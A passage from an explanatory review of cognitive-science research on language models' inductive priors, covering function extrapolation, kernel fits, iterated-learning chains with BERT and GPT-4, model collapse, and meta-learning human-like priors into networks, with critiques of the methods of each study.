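They compared the models' errors with those of two reference learners. A Gaussian process with the kernel that generated the functions gave an estimate of the best possible performance. A nearest-neighbour rule, which repeats the output of the closest example, gave a baseline for simple copying. The Qwen models' errors were generally close to the Gaussian process's and well below the nearest-neighbour rule's. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one did not improve further.

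Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is fairly easy here. The functions and the noise added to them both had a variance of 0.001, so a model that always answered zero would be off by 0.036 on average. The nearest-neighbour rule can't do better than that, because it copies the noise of another example. Even a learner that knew the function exactly would be off by 0.025. The narrow gap between these figures may also help explain why the researchers saw no clear difference in error between functions of one input and functions of four.

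The Gaussian process is a harder reference to beat, but on functions with a short length scale, the models sometimes had lower errors than it did after a few examples. No learner can do better on average than a Gaussian process with the right kernel and settings, so this must be due to chance or a fault in the reference.

Other model families did worse. Of the Llama models, only the 70-billion-weight model ever beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and only occasionally. The Mistral models performed very poorly, and the larger one did worse than the smaller one.

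This experiment mostly measures interpolation, because the test inputs came from the same range as the examples. For a function of one input, a new input is lower or higher than all the earlier ones 4 per cent of the time with 49 examples and 20 per cent of the time with nine.

### Which kernel the answers fit

Akata and colleagues also estimated the models' priors over functions by looking for the kernel that makes the models' answers most probable, as Wilson and colleagues had done with people. They scored each kernel by the average log probability density it gives to the model's answers, given the examples in each prompt.

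For functions of one input, the answers of all three Qwen models scored highest under the Matérn ½ kernel and lowest under the squared-exponential kernel, even when the functions were smooth. The same was true of the Gemma and Llama models. Within the squared-exponential family, short length scales scored much better than long ones. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged about −40 with a length scale of 1 and −3,500 with a length scale of 8.

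These scores are so low that none of the squared-exponential kernels describes the answers well. An average of −3,500 corresponds to answers about 84 standard deviations from the kernel's prediction, and an average of −40 corresponds to about 9. A few answers on the wrong scale could account for much of the gap, because the score depends on the square of each error. In the earlier study, Voudouris and colleagues left the first trials out of their graph because the errors were so large.

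The preference for rough functions may also come from the scoring. A rough kernel makes vaguer predictions, so it penalizes misses less. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel both predict 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.2. If the model answers 0.60, the score is −3.0 under the smooth kernel and 0.6 under the rough one.

Akata and colleagues discovered this problem by testing their method on learners whose kernel they knew. They used a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel to predict smooth functions and scored its predictions in the same way. These predictions were also far more probable under the Matérn ½ kernel than under the squared-exponential kernel that produced them. The method therefore can't show that a language model has a prior favoring jagged functions.

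To correct for this, they added the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions and estimated its size from the answers. This made the score depend more on how close the answers were to each kernel's average prediction. After the correction, the models' answers were more probable under the smoother kernels in some cases. Within the squared-exponential family, they were still more probable under short length scales. This suggests that the models' priors favor functions whose outputs become unrelated over shorter distances than in the smoothest test functions, but not that they favor jagged curves in general.

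The results for functions with several inputs have a similar weakness. The best-scoring kernel became smoother as the number of inputs grew, from Matérn ½ with one input to the squared exponential with three or four. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models favour more regular functions in higher dimensions. But the kernels used for scoring assumed outputs with a variance of 1, a thousand times the functions' actual variance. With four inputs the examples are also far apart, so almost any small output is consistent with the kernels.

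The scores with four inputs fit this explanation. They were nearly the same for the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, and for smooth and jagged functions. They averaged about −0.75 per answer for the squared exponential kernel and −0.88 for Matérn ½. A normal distribution has a log density of −0.75 at its centre if its standard deviation is 0.84, and −0.88 if it is 0.96. The squared exponential may have scored higher only because its predictions were slightly narrower.

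### Training the preference

Akata and colleagues next tried to change the models' priors. They added a small set of new weights to each layer and trained only those, on smooth functions from the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 8. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct number. In reinforcement learning, it produced several answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those that were closer to the correct number than the others.

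Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions closer to those of the Gaussian process. The table gives the average scores under the training kernel after 2,000 steps, where scores nearer zero mean more probable answers.

| Model and test functions | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
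| 8 billion weights, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion weights, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion weights, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, including those on jagged functions, which the models had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning helped the smaller model on smooth functions and made both models worse on jagged ones. Akata and colleagues take this as some evidence that models memorize the kind of function they see in supervised training but learn something more general from reinforcement learning. The supervised 14-billion-parameter model weakens their claim that both methods shift the preference, because its score on smooth functions fell by 190, which the paper misreports as a gain of 190.

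It is also unclear whether the training changed the models' priors or only made their answers less noisy. Both methods raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on smooth functions at every length scale, and the score was still highest at a length scale of 1. When the researchers repeated the training with a Llama model, its answers became more probable under all the kernels. The researchers suggest that this was mainly because the answers became less noisy.

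### People and models on the same task

Akata and colleagues contrast the models' apparent bias toward rough functions with people's bias toward smooth ones. But no people did this task, so the evidence about them comes from other experiments. They also compared no linear or periodic kernels, so the test couldn't have detected the strongest bias that psychologists find in people. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that gave people and current language models the same number pairs to extrapolate. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* compares a neural network's function learning with people's, but the network was trained for that purpose.

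The closest match to function extrapolation is a forecasting task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave language models questions from a 2023 experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people predicted the next values of a random series. Each value is a fixed fraction of the one before, plus noise, so the forecasts show what fraction the forecaster assumes. For the next value, the fractions implied by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true ones, while the smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made errors like people's. The three larger models also showed human-like biases when they forecast further ahead. All six models date from 2023 and 2024. The differences between them are a reason not to treat language models as one kind of learner.

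*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) compared people's share price forecasts with ChatGPT's and found that past returns influenced both in similar ways. Past returns explained 35.2 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's forecasts and 3.4 per cent in people's. The people also had other information about the companies, so this gap is weak evidence about their priors.

*Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) also tested people and models on the same pictures, which showed either a triangle with part of one side missing or part of the path of a thrown ball. They had to choose which of four points the line or ball would reach, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Each row of the table covers 100 puzzles.

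| Path, and share of it visible | People | Gemini 3 Pro preview | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 90% | 100% | 42% | 43% |
| Straight, 60% | 91% | 38% | 26% |
| Straight, 40% | 89% | 43% | 23% |
| Parabola, 90% | 100% | 30% | 35% |
| Parabola, 60% | 54% | 32% | 25% |
| Parabola, 40% | 52% | 24% | 33% |

People were much better with straight lines, and they lost most of their advantage on the parabolas when less of the path was visible. But these accuracy figures do not show what anyone expected. A model may fail because it can't locate the line in the picture, and some models chose the point furthest to the right. The wrong answers would be more informative about priors. If people who missed the parabola mostly chose the point where a straight line would land, they would be making the same error as the students who learned the arch.

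Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* that models which take pictures as input share at least one human extrapolation bias.

An experimenter could easily compare people and language models directly by putting the number pairs from the bar-length experiment in a prompt and asking about amounts below 30 and above 70. People would need to have all the examples in view while they answer, as the model does, because León Villagrá and colleagues found that relying on memory makes extrapolation worse.

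## Chains run on language models

A language model can serve as every learner in a chain. In the simplest design, the model's weights stay fixed and each prompt contains data generated from its previous answer. This design automatically meets two of the conditions for reaching the learners' prior. All the learners have the same prior because they are all the same model, and each answer depends only on the one before because the model keeps no memory between prompts. It is much less certain that the model interprets the data as the experimenter assumes, or that its answers are samples from a posterior.

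### Sentences rebuilt one word at a time

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) ran an early chain of this kind on BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. Each step hid one randomly chosen word of a sentence and replaced it with a word drawn from BERT's probabilities, and the chain ran for thousands of steps. In the paper's illustration, "food was running short, and winters were colder" becomes "time was running short" and then "time was running out". Eventually nothing of the first sentence remains, and the chain produces the kinds of sentence to which BERT assigns high probability.

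BERT learned to predict each word separately, so its predictions may not be consistent with any single probability distribution over sentences. A chain that resamples the words in a fixed order will settle into a distribution, but another order may lead to a different one. Yamakoshi and colleagues chose which word to resample at random at each step, because a theorem by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues shows that this procedure has a single final distribution. If BERT's predictions are accurate enough, that distribution matches the distribution of the training text.

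The chains sometimes got stuck. For example, once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", no single word of the name is likely to change while the other two stay. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore gave each round a 1 in 1,000 chance of blanking the whole sentence and starting again.

They could also check the result against the text on which BERT trained. Across 5,000 sentences from the chains, the frequency ranks of words correlated at 0.75 with those in the training text, though the sentences contained slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. When 1,016 people rated sentences for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100, short sentences from the chains scored about 10 points below short ones from Wikipedia, and long ones did worse. One sentence that received a low rating was "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

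### GPT-4 in the chain

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to study quantities instead of sentences. They told GPT-4 the age of a random man and asked what age he might reach, as a single number. If it answered 78, the next prompt gave an age picked at random between 1 and 78, much as in the chains with people. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 1 so that GPT-4 drew its answers from its unaltered output probabilities.

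Zhu and Griffiths ran the same kind of chain for the other five everyday quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues had used with people. The most common answers matched people's for all six. The distributions sometimes differed, most of all for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more accurately. Zhu and Griffiths estimate that the lifespan chains settled after 2 steps and the film-takings chains after 11, so almost no steps remained to confirm that the film-takings chains had settled.

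The causal chains used a story about a protein that might switch on a gene. GPT-4 saw how many of 16 DNA fragments were active without the protein and how many of 16 were active with it. It then estimated two strengths, w₀ for the background causes and w₁ for the protein. If the protein helps, a fragment exposed to it is active with probability

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

If the protein prevents activity, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). The computer used GPT-4's two estimates to generate the next pair of samples.

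The priors from these chains resembled the human priors from Yeung and Griffiths's experiments, but Zhu and Griffiths compared the two by eye because they had only published figures of the human results. They also compared the priors for the coin and everyday quantities by eye.

They tested the causal priors numerically by asking GPT-4 for further judgements, with samples of 8, 16 or 32 fragments, and comparing its answers with the average predictions of Bayesian models that had different priors. The alternatives included a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally probable, and the "sparse and strong" prior, which favours a single strong cause.

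| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein helps: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Protein helps: error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Protein prevents: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Protein prevents: error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The chains' prior had a slightly smaller error than the uniform prior when the protein promoted activity, and a larger error when the protein prevented it. If GPT-4 does sample, part of every error in the table comes from the scatter of its answers, which no prior could remove. The differences between priors would then look smaller than they are. Even so, the table is only weak evidence that the chains found GPT-4's own prior, because the uniform prior, which contains no information, did about as well.

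In the coin chains, GPT-4 saw the number of heads in 10 tosses and predicted the number in 100 more. The computer then simulated 10 new tosses, using the predicted proportion of heads as the probability. The predictions gradually moved until most were close to 0 or 100 heads.

Zhu and Griffiths describe this U-shaped distribution as matching people's priors. But they compare it with human chains in which Reali and Griffiths's students learned names for objects. GPT-4 did the coin task, where human chains moved towards an even split, the opposite direction from GPT-4's.

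### A coin chain with no prior in it

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, doubted that GPT-4 expects nearly every coin to be completely biased. They showed that a model could produce the same U shape without sampling from any posterior.

Suppose that after 3 heads in 10 tosses, a model always predicts 30 heads in the next 100. This is the maximum-likelihood answer, because 3 heads in 10 is more probable with a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time than with any other coin. The computer then simulates 10 tosses of that coin and gets, say, 4 heads. The model predicts 40, and the chain continues.

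At each step, the expected number of heads equals the number the model was just shown, so the average over many chains stays at 3. Each chain moves up and down, but it can't leave 0 or 10 once it gets there. A model shown no heads predicts none, so the next 10 tosses are all tails. Likewise, 10 heads always lead to 10 more.

Every chain eventually reaches one of these two ends. If a share p of the chains end at 10 heads and the rest at 0, the average is 10p, which must still be 3, so 30 per cent of the chains end at all heads and 70 per cent at all tails. The split depends only on where the chains start. Chains that start from 5 heads split evenly between the ends, which looks just like a symmetrical U-shaped prior.

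The chains wander slowly, so about a third of those that start from 3 heads would still be between the ends after 12 steps, the length Zhu and Griffiths used.

Zhu and Griffiths list their coin chains as settled after one step, although they also describe a gradual shift towards the ends. The only test they name, Mann-Whitney, mainly detects whether one set of answers tends to be higher than another. If they also used it for the coins, it would have missed chains that spread out equally in both directions.

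A temperature of 1 doesn't rule out this kind of copying. If a model gives the answer "30" nearly all the probability after seeing 3 heads in 10 flips, sampling will produce "30" nearly every time. A learner who considered all biases equally probable and sampled from the posterior would give answers that average 33, with a standard deviation of about 13. The prompt also asks for a prediction, and someone asked to predict would normally give their best guess.

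### Changing where the chain starts

Where a chain ends depends on where it starts if the model copies proportions, but not if it samples from its posterior. Cui and Yu therefore started coin chains from every number of heads between 0 and 10. They tested six models at a temperature of 1, using Zhu and Griffiths's prompts.

| Model | Does the end depend on the start? | Where the chains end |
|---|---|---|
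| GPT-4o mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in the proportions copying predicts |
| GPT-4o | No | Nearly always all heads |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | No | Towards all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | A bell shape around half heads |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | A bell shape around half heads |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | No | Mostly low shares of heads |

GPT-4o avoids predicting 0 heads, so its chains can leave all tails but not all heads, and every chain ends at all heads. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o expects coins to land heads every time. Gemma 2 avoids predicting all heads. Cui and Yu suggest that both models may copy the proportion of heads in the tosses they have seen, except when those tosses are all the same.

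The two Claude models were most like people on this task, since their chains also settled around an even split. Cui and Yu offer an alternative explanation of Zhu and Griffiths's coin result, but they did not test the original GPT-4, so they have not shown that it copies proportions.

In lifespan chains, all the models reached similar distributions from different starting values. A model that maximized likelihood would predict that a 40-year-old man will die at 40, because he is most likely to be observed at that age if he lives only 40 years. None of the models did this, so Cui and Yu conclude that they were sampling.

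That conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner can use prior knowledge without sampling. Suppose a model always predicts 80 for men under 75, and five years more than the current age for older men. Its chains would settle around 80 within a few steps from any start, but their narrow spread would not measure how much the model expects lifespans to vary. A model that always answered 40 after 3 heads, 50 after 5 and 60 after 7 would produce a bell-shaped distribution of answers around 50. Its standard deviation would be about 9, due entirely to the computer's coin tosses.

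Cui and Yu's test can therefore rule out that a model is sampling, but can't confirm that it is. They acknowledge that some fixed rules might converge from every starting point, but argue that such convergence usually indicates a prior. They may well be right, but the final distribution need not be that prior.

The problem is worse where nobody knows the right answer, as when Zhu and Griffiths used chains to estimate when GPT-4 expects three future events to happen. They asked it when AI might surpass people in all areas if AI reached human level by a given year. They then picked a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. The median answer was 2042 for superhuman AI, and similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

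A model with no prior over dates could produce much the same results. If it always added ten years to the year in the prompt, the chains would settle at a median of about 2043, wherever they started. Adding 11 years would give about 2045, and 14 would give about 2050. The medians may reflect GPT-4's estimate of the time between the first step and the second, combined with the computer's rule for choosing years.

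An experimenter can check directly whether a language model answers like a sampler by repeating the same prompt and looking at the spread of answers. Ten coin tosses can give only 11 different numbers of heads, so a few hundred repeats for each number are enough. The experimenter can also use these answers to calculate where a chain would settle. This check is much harder to run on people because they remember their earlier answers.

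### Whether people just copy proportions

The objection could also apply to people. Chains of people who copied proportions would end with one word per object too, as Reali and Griffiths's chains of students did.

But copying eliminates words too slowly to explain the students' chains. If each student had chosen words at random in the proportions they saw, 85 per cent of the chains that started from an even split would still have contained both words after four generations, as would 73 per cent of those that started from 3 uses in 10 and 34 per cent of those that started from 1 in 10. In the experiment, every student used a single word for each object by then. Copying also can't explain the human coin chains, because it would have kept the average split at 9:1, and the chains moved towards an even split.

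Reali and Griffiths had worked out what happens if learners give their best estimate instead of sampling. After x uses of a word in 10, that estimate is (x + a)/(10 + 2a), where the number a describes the prior. They proved that a chain of such learners is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model in genetics, in which variants of a gene become more or less common by chance and mutation brings back variants that have disappeared. The prior corresponds to mutation, and Cui and Yu's copying model is the case with no mutation.

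For these learners, the chain ends in a U shape if a is below about 0.56, whereas the threshold is 1 for learners who sample. A U-shaped result therefore still indicates that people expect one word to dominate, but the estimate of a depends on how they answer. When a is very small, an experimenter who wrongly assumes sampling will infer about twice its true value.

Exact copying is harder to interpret. The formula gives x/10 when a is zero, which is the strongest possible expectation of extreme frequencies. But a learner who starts out considering all frequencies equally probable, and reports the most probable one after seeing the data, also answers x/10. A model that copies proportions, as GPT-4o mini seems to, could have either prior.

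### Patterns passed on as pictures or words

Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, ran chains with 348 people and with GPT-4. They used seven-by-seven grids of red and white squares. In image-only chains, a person saw a grid for five seconds and reproduced it from memory for the next person. In the other chains, one person described the grid in words and the next drew it from the description. Each design had 100 chains of ten grids for people and 100 for GPT-4.

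The comparison relies on the result that adding descriptions will not change where the chains settle if people expect the same patterns when they see a grid as when they read a description of one. If the two kinds of chain settle in different places, then the priors differ.

Adding descriptions made people's grids simpler and easier to put into words, with more stripes, squares and checkerboards. Descriptions also simplified GPT-4's grids, but significantly less on all three measures of complexity. Kumar and colleagues conclude that people's expectations about images and about descriptions differ more than GPT-4's do, and that GPT-4 may rely on language even when it works with pictures.

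However, GPT-4 did a different task from the people, because it copied grids instead of remembering them. In its image-only chains, it could see the picture while it wrote out the grid as rows of 1s and 0s, and the prompt told it to be as accurate as possible. Even these chains therefore passed through text at every step. If GPT-4 copied perfectly, the random starting grid would never change.

GPT-4 made many copying errors, and its grids changed more at each step than people's did. But a misread square need not reflect any expectation about patterns. GPT-4's grids may be complex partly because the chains started from random grids, which copying errors never simplified. Kumar and colleagues note that their chains were short. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4 a degraded picture, so that it had to fill in what it couldn't see.

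### Training each model on the last one's output

In another kind of chain, each model trains on text that the previous model wrote. Because training changes the weights, this kind of chain depends on the in-weights prior, unlike the chains described so far, which depend on the in-context prior.

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a small example by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik. They ran 300 generations of ten simple networks, which learned the meanings of quantifiers (words such as "all" or "most"). Many real quantifiers are monotone. For example, if "at least three" is true of a group, it stays true when the group grows, whereas "an even number of" can become false. The networks learned monotone quantifiers slightly more easily, and chains that began with random quantifiers moved towards monotone ones.

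Researchers usually study such chains in language models because they fear model collapse, the loss of variety and quality when models train on their own output. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treat collapse as iterated learning. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two 2023 models with about 7 billion weights each. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the training data for the next generation. Every generation started from the same original model, so that all the learners had the same prior, as the convergence proof requires.

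Guo and colleagues expected the text to become more systematic before it got worse. In human experiments, passing a language from one learner to the next makes it simpler, but it stays expressive only if people also have to communicate with it. The researchers therefore ran a filtered version that kept the 70 per cent of passages that scored best on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them. Their compositionality score measures how closely similarity in meaning corresponds to similarity in sentence structure.

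| LLaMA-2, English | Starting text | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Different words in use | 28,412 | 23,247 | 14,209 | 22,847 |

Keeping a random 70 per cent instead left compositionality at 0.33, close to the result with no filter. Irregular verbs became regular, rare ones first. The models were writing "wringed" by generation 3, while "went" lasted until about generation 10. Rare sentence types also disappeared first. The rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of its original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter.

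Guo and colleagues also started from artificial text that was already completely regular, to test whether the early rise in compositionality was only a clean-up of messy text. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. This rise is too small to settle the question, because scores from separate runs of the main experiment varied by as much as 0.04 by generation 10.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the state after ten generations can be read as the model's prior over language. But they also estimate that the chains would need about 17 generations to come close to settling, or 25 to 30 by another of their estimates. Their sampling settings also removed rare forms. They used a temperature of 0.8, which favours probable words, and excluded the least probable ones. If two words compete for a place and one has a 10 per cent share, the model writes that word 6 per cent of the time at this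 temperature. Even if each new model copied the shares perfectly, this would fall to 3 and then about 1.3 per cent over the next two generations. At a temperature of 1, compositionality still fell, but only to 0.37, so part of the apparent prior comes from the sampling settings.

### The comparison with human regularization

Guo and colleagues report that rare forms disappeared from the models' text along a curve that closely matches a human one, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. They took the human curve from Morgan and Levy's *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning* (2016).

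That paper contains no experiment with human learners. Morgan and Levy used a large collection of books to measure how strongly writers prefer one order over the other in 594 English expressions of the form "X and Y". Writers prefer "bread and butter" to "butter and bread" by 99 to 1, but "radio and television" to "television and radio" by only 63 to 37. Preferences were stronger for more common expressions, so the order of those expressions varied least. The models' text showed the opposite pattern, with variety falling most among the rarest types of sentence.

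The mismatch may come from two meanings of "regular". Morgan and Levy use the word for a lack of variation, and warn that this differs from following a general rule. A verb whose past tense is always "went" is regular in their sense but irregular in the ordinary one. Common irregular verbs resist change in English, which agrees with the results for "went" and "wringed", but Morgan and Levy's curve does not measure this resistance.

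Morgan and Levy's simulations are more useful for interpreting chains. In a standard chain of Bayesian learners, the final strength of a preference did not depend on how often learners heard the expression. It did when each speaker slightly exaggerated the preference they had learned. The prior kept pulling the preference back for rare expressions, but for common ones the exaggeration accumulated over generations. A small bias in how speakers produce language can therefore create a pattern that looks as if it came from the learners' prior. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 might have a similar effect in a chain of language models.

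### Chains of rewriting and translation

Most recent studies that run chains on language models examine how a text changes as models process it repeatedly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied repeated translation and found that the amount of distortion depends on how similar the intermediate languages are to the original language and how common they are in the models' training data.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models that always chose the most probable next word usually reached a text that no longer changed, or a short cycle of texts. A chain that follows a fixed rule must repeat itself once it returns to an earlier text. When the models sampled words at random, variety could rise or fall, depending on the model and the starting text.

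Instructions can also determine the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a study in which 15 language-model agents passed on a message with little loss. The agents were instructed to be as accurate as possible, and the accuracy vanished when the researchers removed that instruction. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar instruction in their grid experiment, so its image-only chains may reflect the instruction more than any expectation about patterns.

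*Lost Before Translation* (2026) had people read texts before and after they were passed from model to model 100 times. Readers found the later versions more polished and credible, although these had lost facts, emotional force and some of their range of viewpoints. A chain of models may therefore drift towards text that people like to read, but none of these four studies estimates a prior.

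## Training networks to have human priors

Chains and kernel fits measure the prior a network has after training. A researcher can also choose a prior first and train a network to have it, usually by meta-learning. The network trains on thousands of small learning tasks until it gets better at learning new ones of the same kind. The mixture of training tasks then acts as its prior, as it did for the models trained on straight lines with different slopes.

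### Why practice approximates Bayes's rule

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 tasks, each consisting of two tosses of one coin. In half the tasks the coin is fair, and in the other half it lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The first toss comes up heads in about 700 tasks, 250 with fair coins and 450 with biased ones. In about 530 of those 700, the second toss is heads too. The network's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so after one head its best estimate of the probability of a second is 530/700, or 76 per cent. That estimate earns −0.55 on average, while an estimate of 90 per cent earns −0.64. Bayes's rule also gives 76 per cent for a learner who starts out considering the two coins equally likely.

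Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain that this holds for any distribution of tasks, by a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975. Let p(x) be the Bayesian probability of the next observation x, given the data so far, and let q(x) be the network's. The network's average score is

Σ p(x) log q(x) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. No predictor does better on average than the Bayesian one, so training pushes the network towards it.

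Binz and colleagues give the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the average lengths of different species have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. Bayes's rule gives a prediction of 13.8 cm, a little below the three insects' average of 14.3 cm. A network trained on many such species gave nearly the same predictions.

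The theorem describes the best possible network, but training may not find it. Binz and colleagues know of no proof that it will, though in practice networks often come close. The score is also an average over the practice tasks, so it is a poor guide to what the network will do with data that those tasks almost never produce, such as an insect two metres long.

Meta-learning can give a network either an in-weights prior or an in-context prior. Griffiths and colleagues describe both versions in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* The first looks for starting weights from which a little ordinary training will solve a new task, and these weights act as an in-weights prior. The second trains the network to learn each new task from examples in its input, which gives it an in-context prior. Akata and colleagues' attempt to shift Qwen models towards smooth functions resembles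 the second version, except that it began with a language model that was already trained.

### A prior over grammars

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) gave neural networks a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on form a language whose rule is "one or more copies of AB". English has a similar pattern in phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library", where A is a preposition and B is a noun phrase.

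McCoy and Griffiths wrote a program that builds rules for languages at random from a few basic operations, such as joining strings, choosing between them and repeating them. Rules that need fewer operations come up more often, so the program defines a prior that favours simple languages. They had wanted to start from an earlier prior by Yang and Piantadosi, but 94.4 per cent of the languages they drew from it contained only one string, so they changed the operations. They therefore chose the prior they trained into the network partly because it produced useful practice tasks.

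McCoy and Griffiths trained an LSTM on 25,000 languages. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on 10 to 200 strings to predict the next symbol, and tested it on 1,000 other strings. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

The test used 56 languages that the network had not practised on. An identical network without the practice needed about ten times as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner to reach a given level of performance, while the practised network did nearly as well as the Bayesian learner. However, the Bayesian learner used its own prior, because it performed worse with the new operations. The comparison therefore shows that the practised network learns from few examples, but not that it reproduces the posterior of the prior it practised on.

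McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. They also gave the networks pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often each network assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

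| Test | Standard network | Practised network |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, large network, all the data | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Perplexity, large network, half the data | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Perplexity, small network, 1/32 of the data | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Sentence pairs, plausible sentences, without recursion tests | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Sentence pairs, implausible sentences, without recursion tests | 71.2% | 72.1% |

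With all the data, the prior changed perplexity by only 0.4 per cent. In some settings with less data, the effect was much larger, as one would expect of a prior.

The last two rows leave out the tests of recursion, in which a network must prefer "The book on the chair in the room is blue" to "The book was on the chair in the room is blue". The tests add more and more phrases in the middle, and the practised network usually did better on the deeper sentences. These tests account for most of its advantage on the two sets of pairs in the table, and without them the difference on plausible sentences is no larger than chance would produce. The practised network also had a small advantage on two other sets, but McCoy and Griffiths found no clear pattern in which kinds of grammar it handled better.

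The gain in recursion is good evidence that the network acquired this prior, because repetition was one of the operations used to generate the practice languages. Another operation copied part of a string, and when a sentence occurred twice in a row, the practised network also raised the probability of the second occurrence more than the standard network did. By the same reasoning, the prior has little to do with most of English grammar.

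The installed prior depends on the training method and the architecture as well as the practice tasks. When McCoy and Griffiths pooled the 25,000 languages and trained a network on them in the ordinary way, it did substantially worse than a network trained by meta-learning. Transformers also took on the prior less well than LSTMs. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that children acquire their biases by meta-learning, or that this prior is the human one. They suggest installing rival priors in different networks and seeing which network learns most like a person.

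### Patterns that people find simple

Training a network to have a human prior requires tasks that reflect that prior. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to collect such tasks from people. They ran a chain in which each person saw a four-by-four board of red and white squares with one square covered, and guessed the covered square's colour. The next person saw the completed board with a different square covered. The BERT chains did the same with the words of a sentence.

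They kept the 500 boards that came up most often. For comparison, they trained a small network to fill in covered squares on these boards, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then ran the same kind of chain with the network in place of people. The two sets of boards had similar numbers of red squares.

In the main task, a player uncovers squares one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on boards made by people than on machine-made boards, but a network trained only on the human-made boards did better on the machine-made ones. Although its training tasks came from the human prior, the network learned something else, perhaps statistical regularities that both kinds of board shared.

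Kumar and colleagues then also trained the network to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board.

| What the network had to predict | Human-made boards compared with machine-made ones |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Worse |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| A list of the positions of the red squares | Worse |
| Descriptions written by people | Better, as for people |
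| Short drawing programs from basic moves | No significant difference |
| Drawing programs that reuse learned parts | Better, as for people |

People described the boards using ideas such as lines, letters and a "U shape". The programs with reusable parts came to contain some of the same ideas. Boards that people could describe briefly tended to have short programs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that abstraction matters more than language itself.

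It is somewhat unclear which prior the boards represent. The instructions asked people which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule", so the chain collected boards that people consider simple, which may not be the boards they expect to see.

### Tasks written by a language model

Collecting tasks from people is expensive, and Lucas and colleagues thought it unrealistic to measure directly how common different functions are in the world. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* instead uses tasks written by Claude 2, a 2023 language model. Its method is called ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

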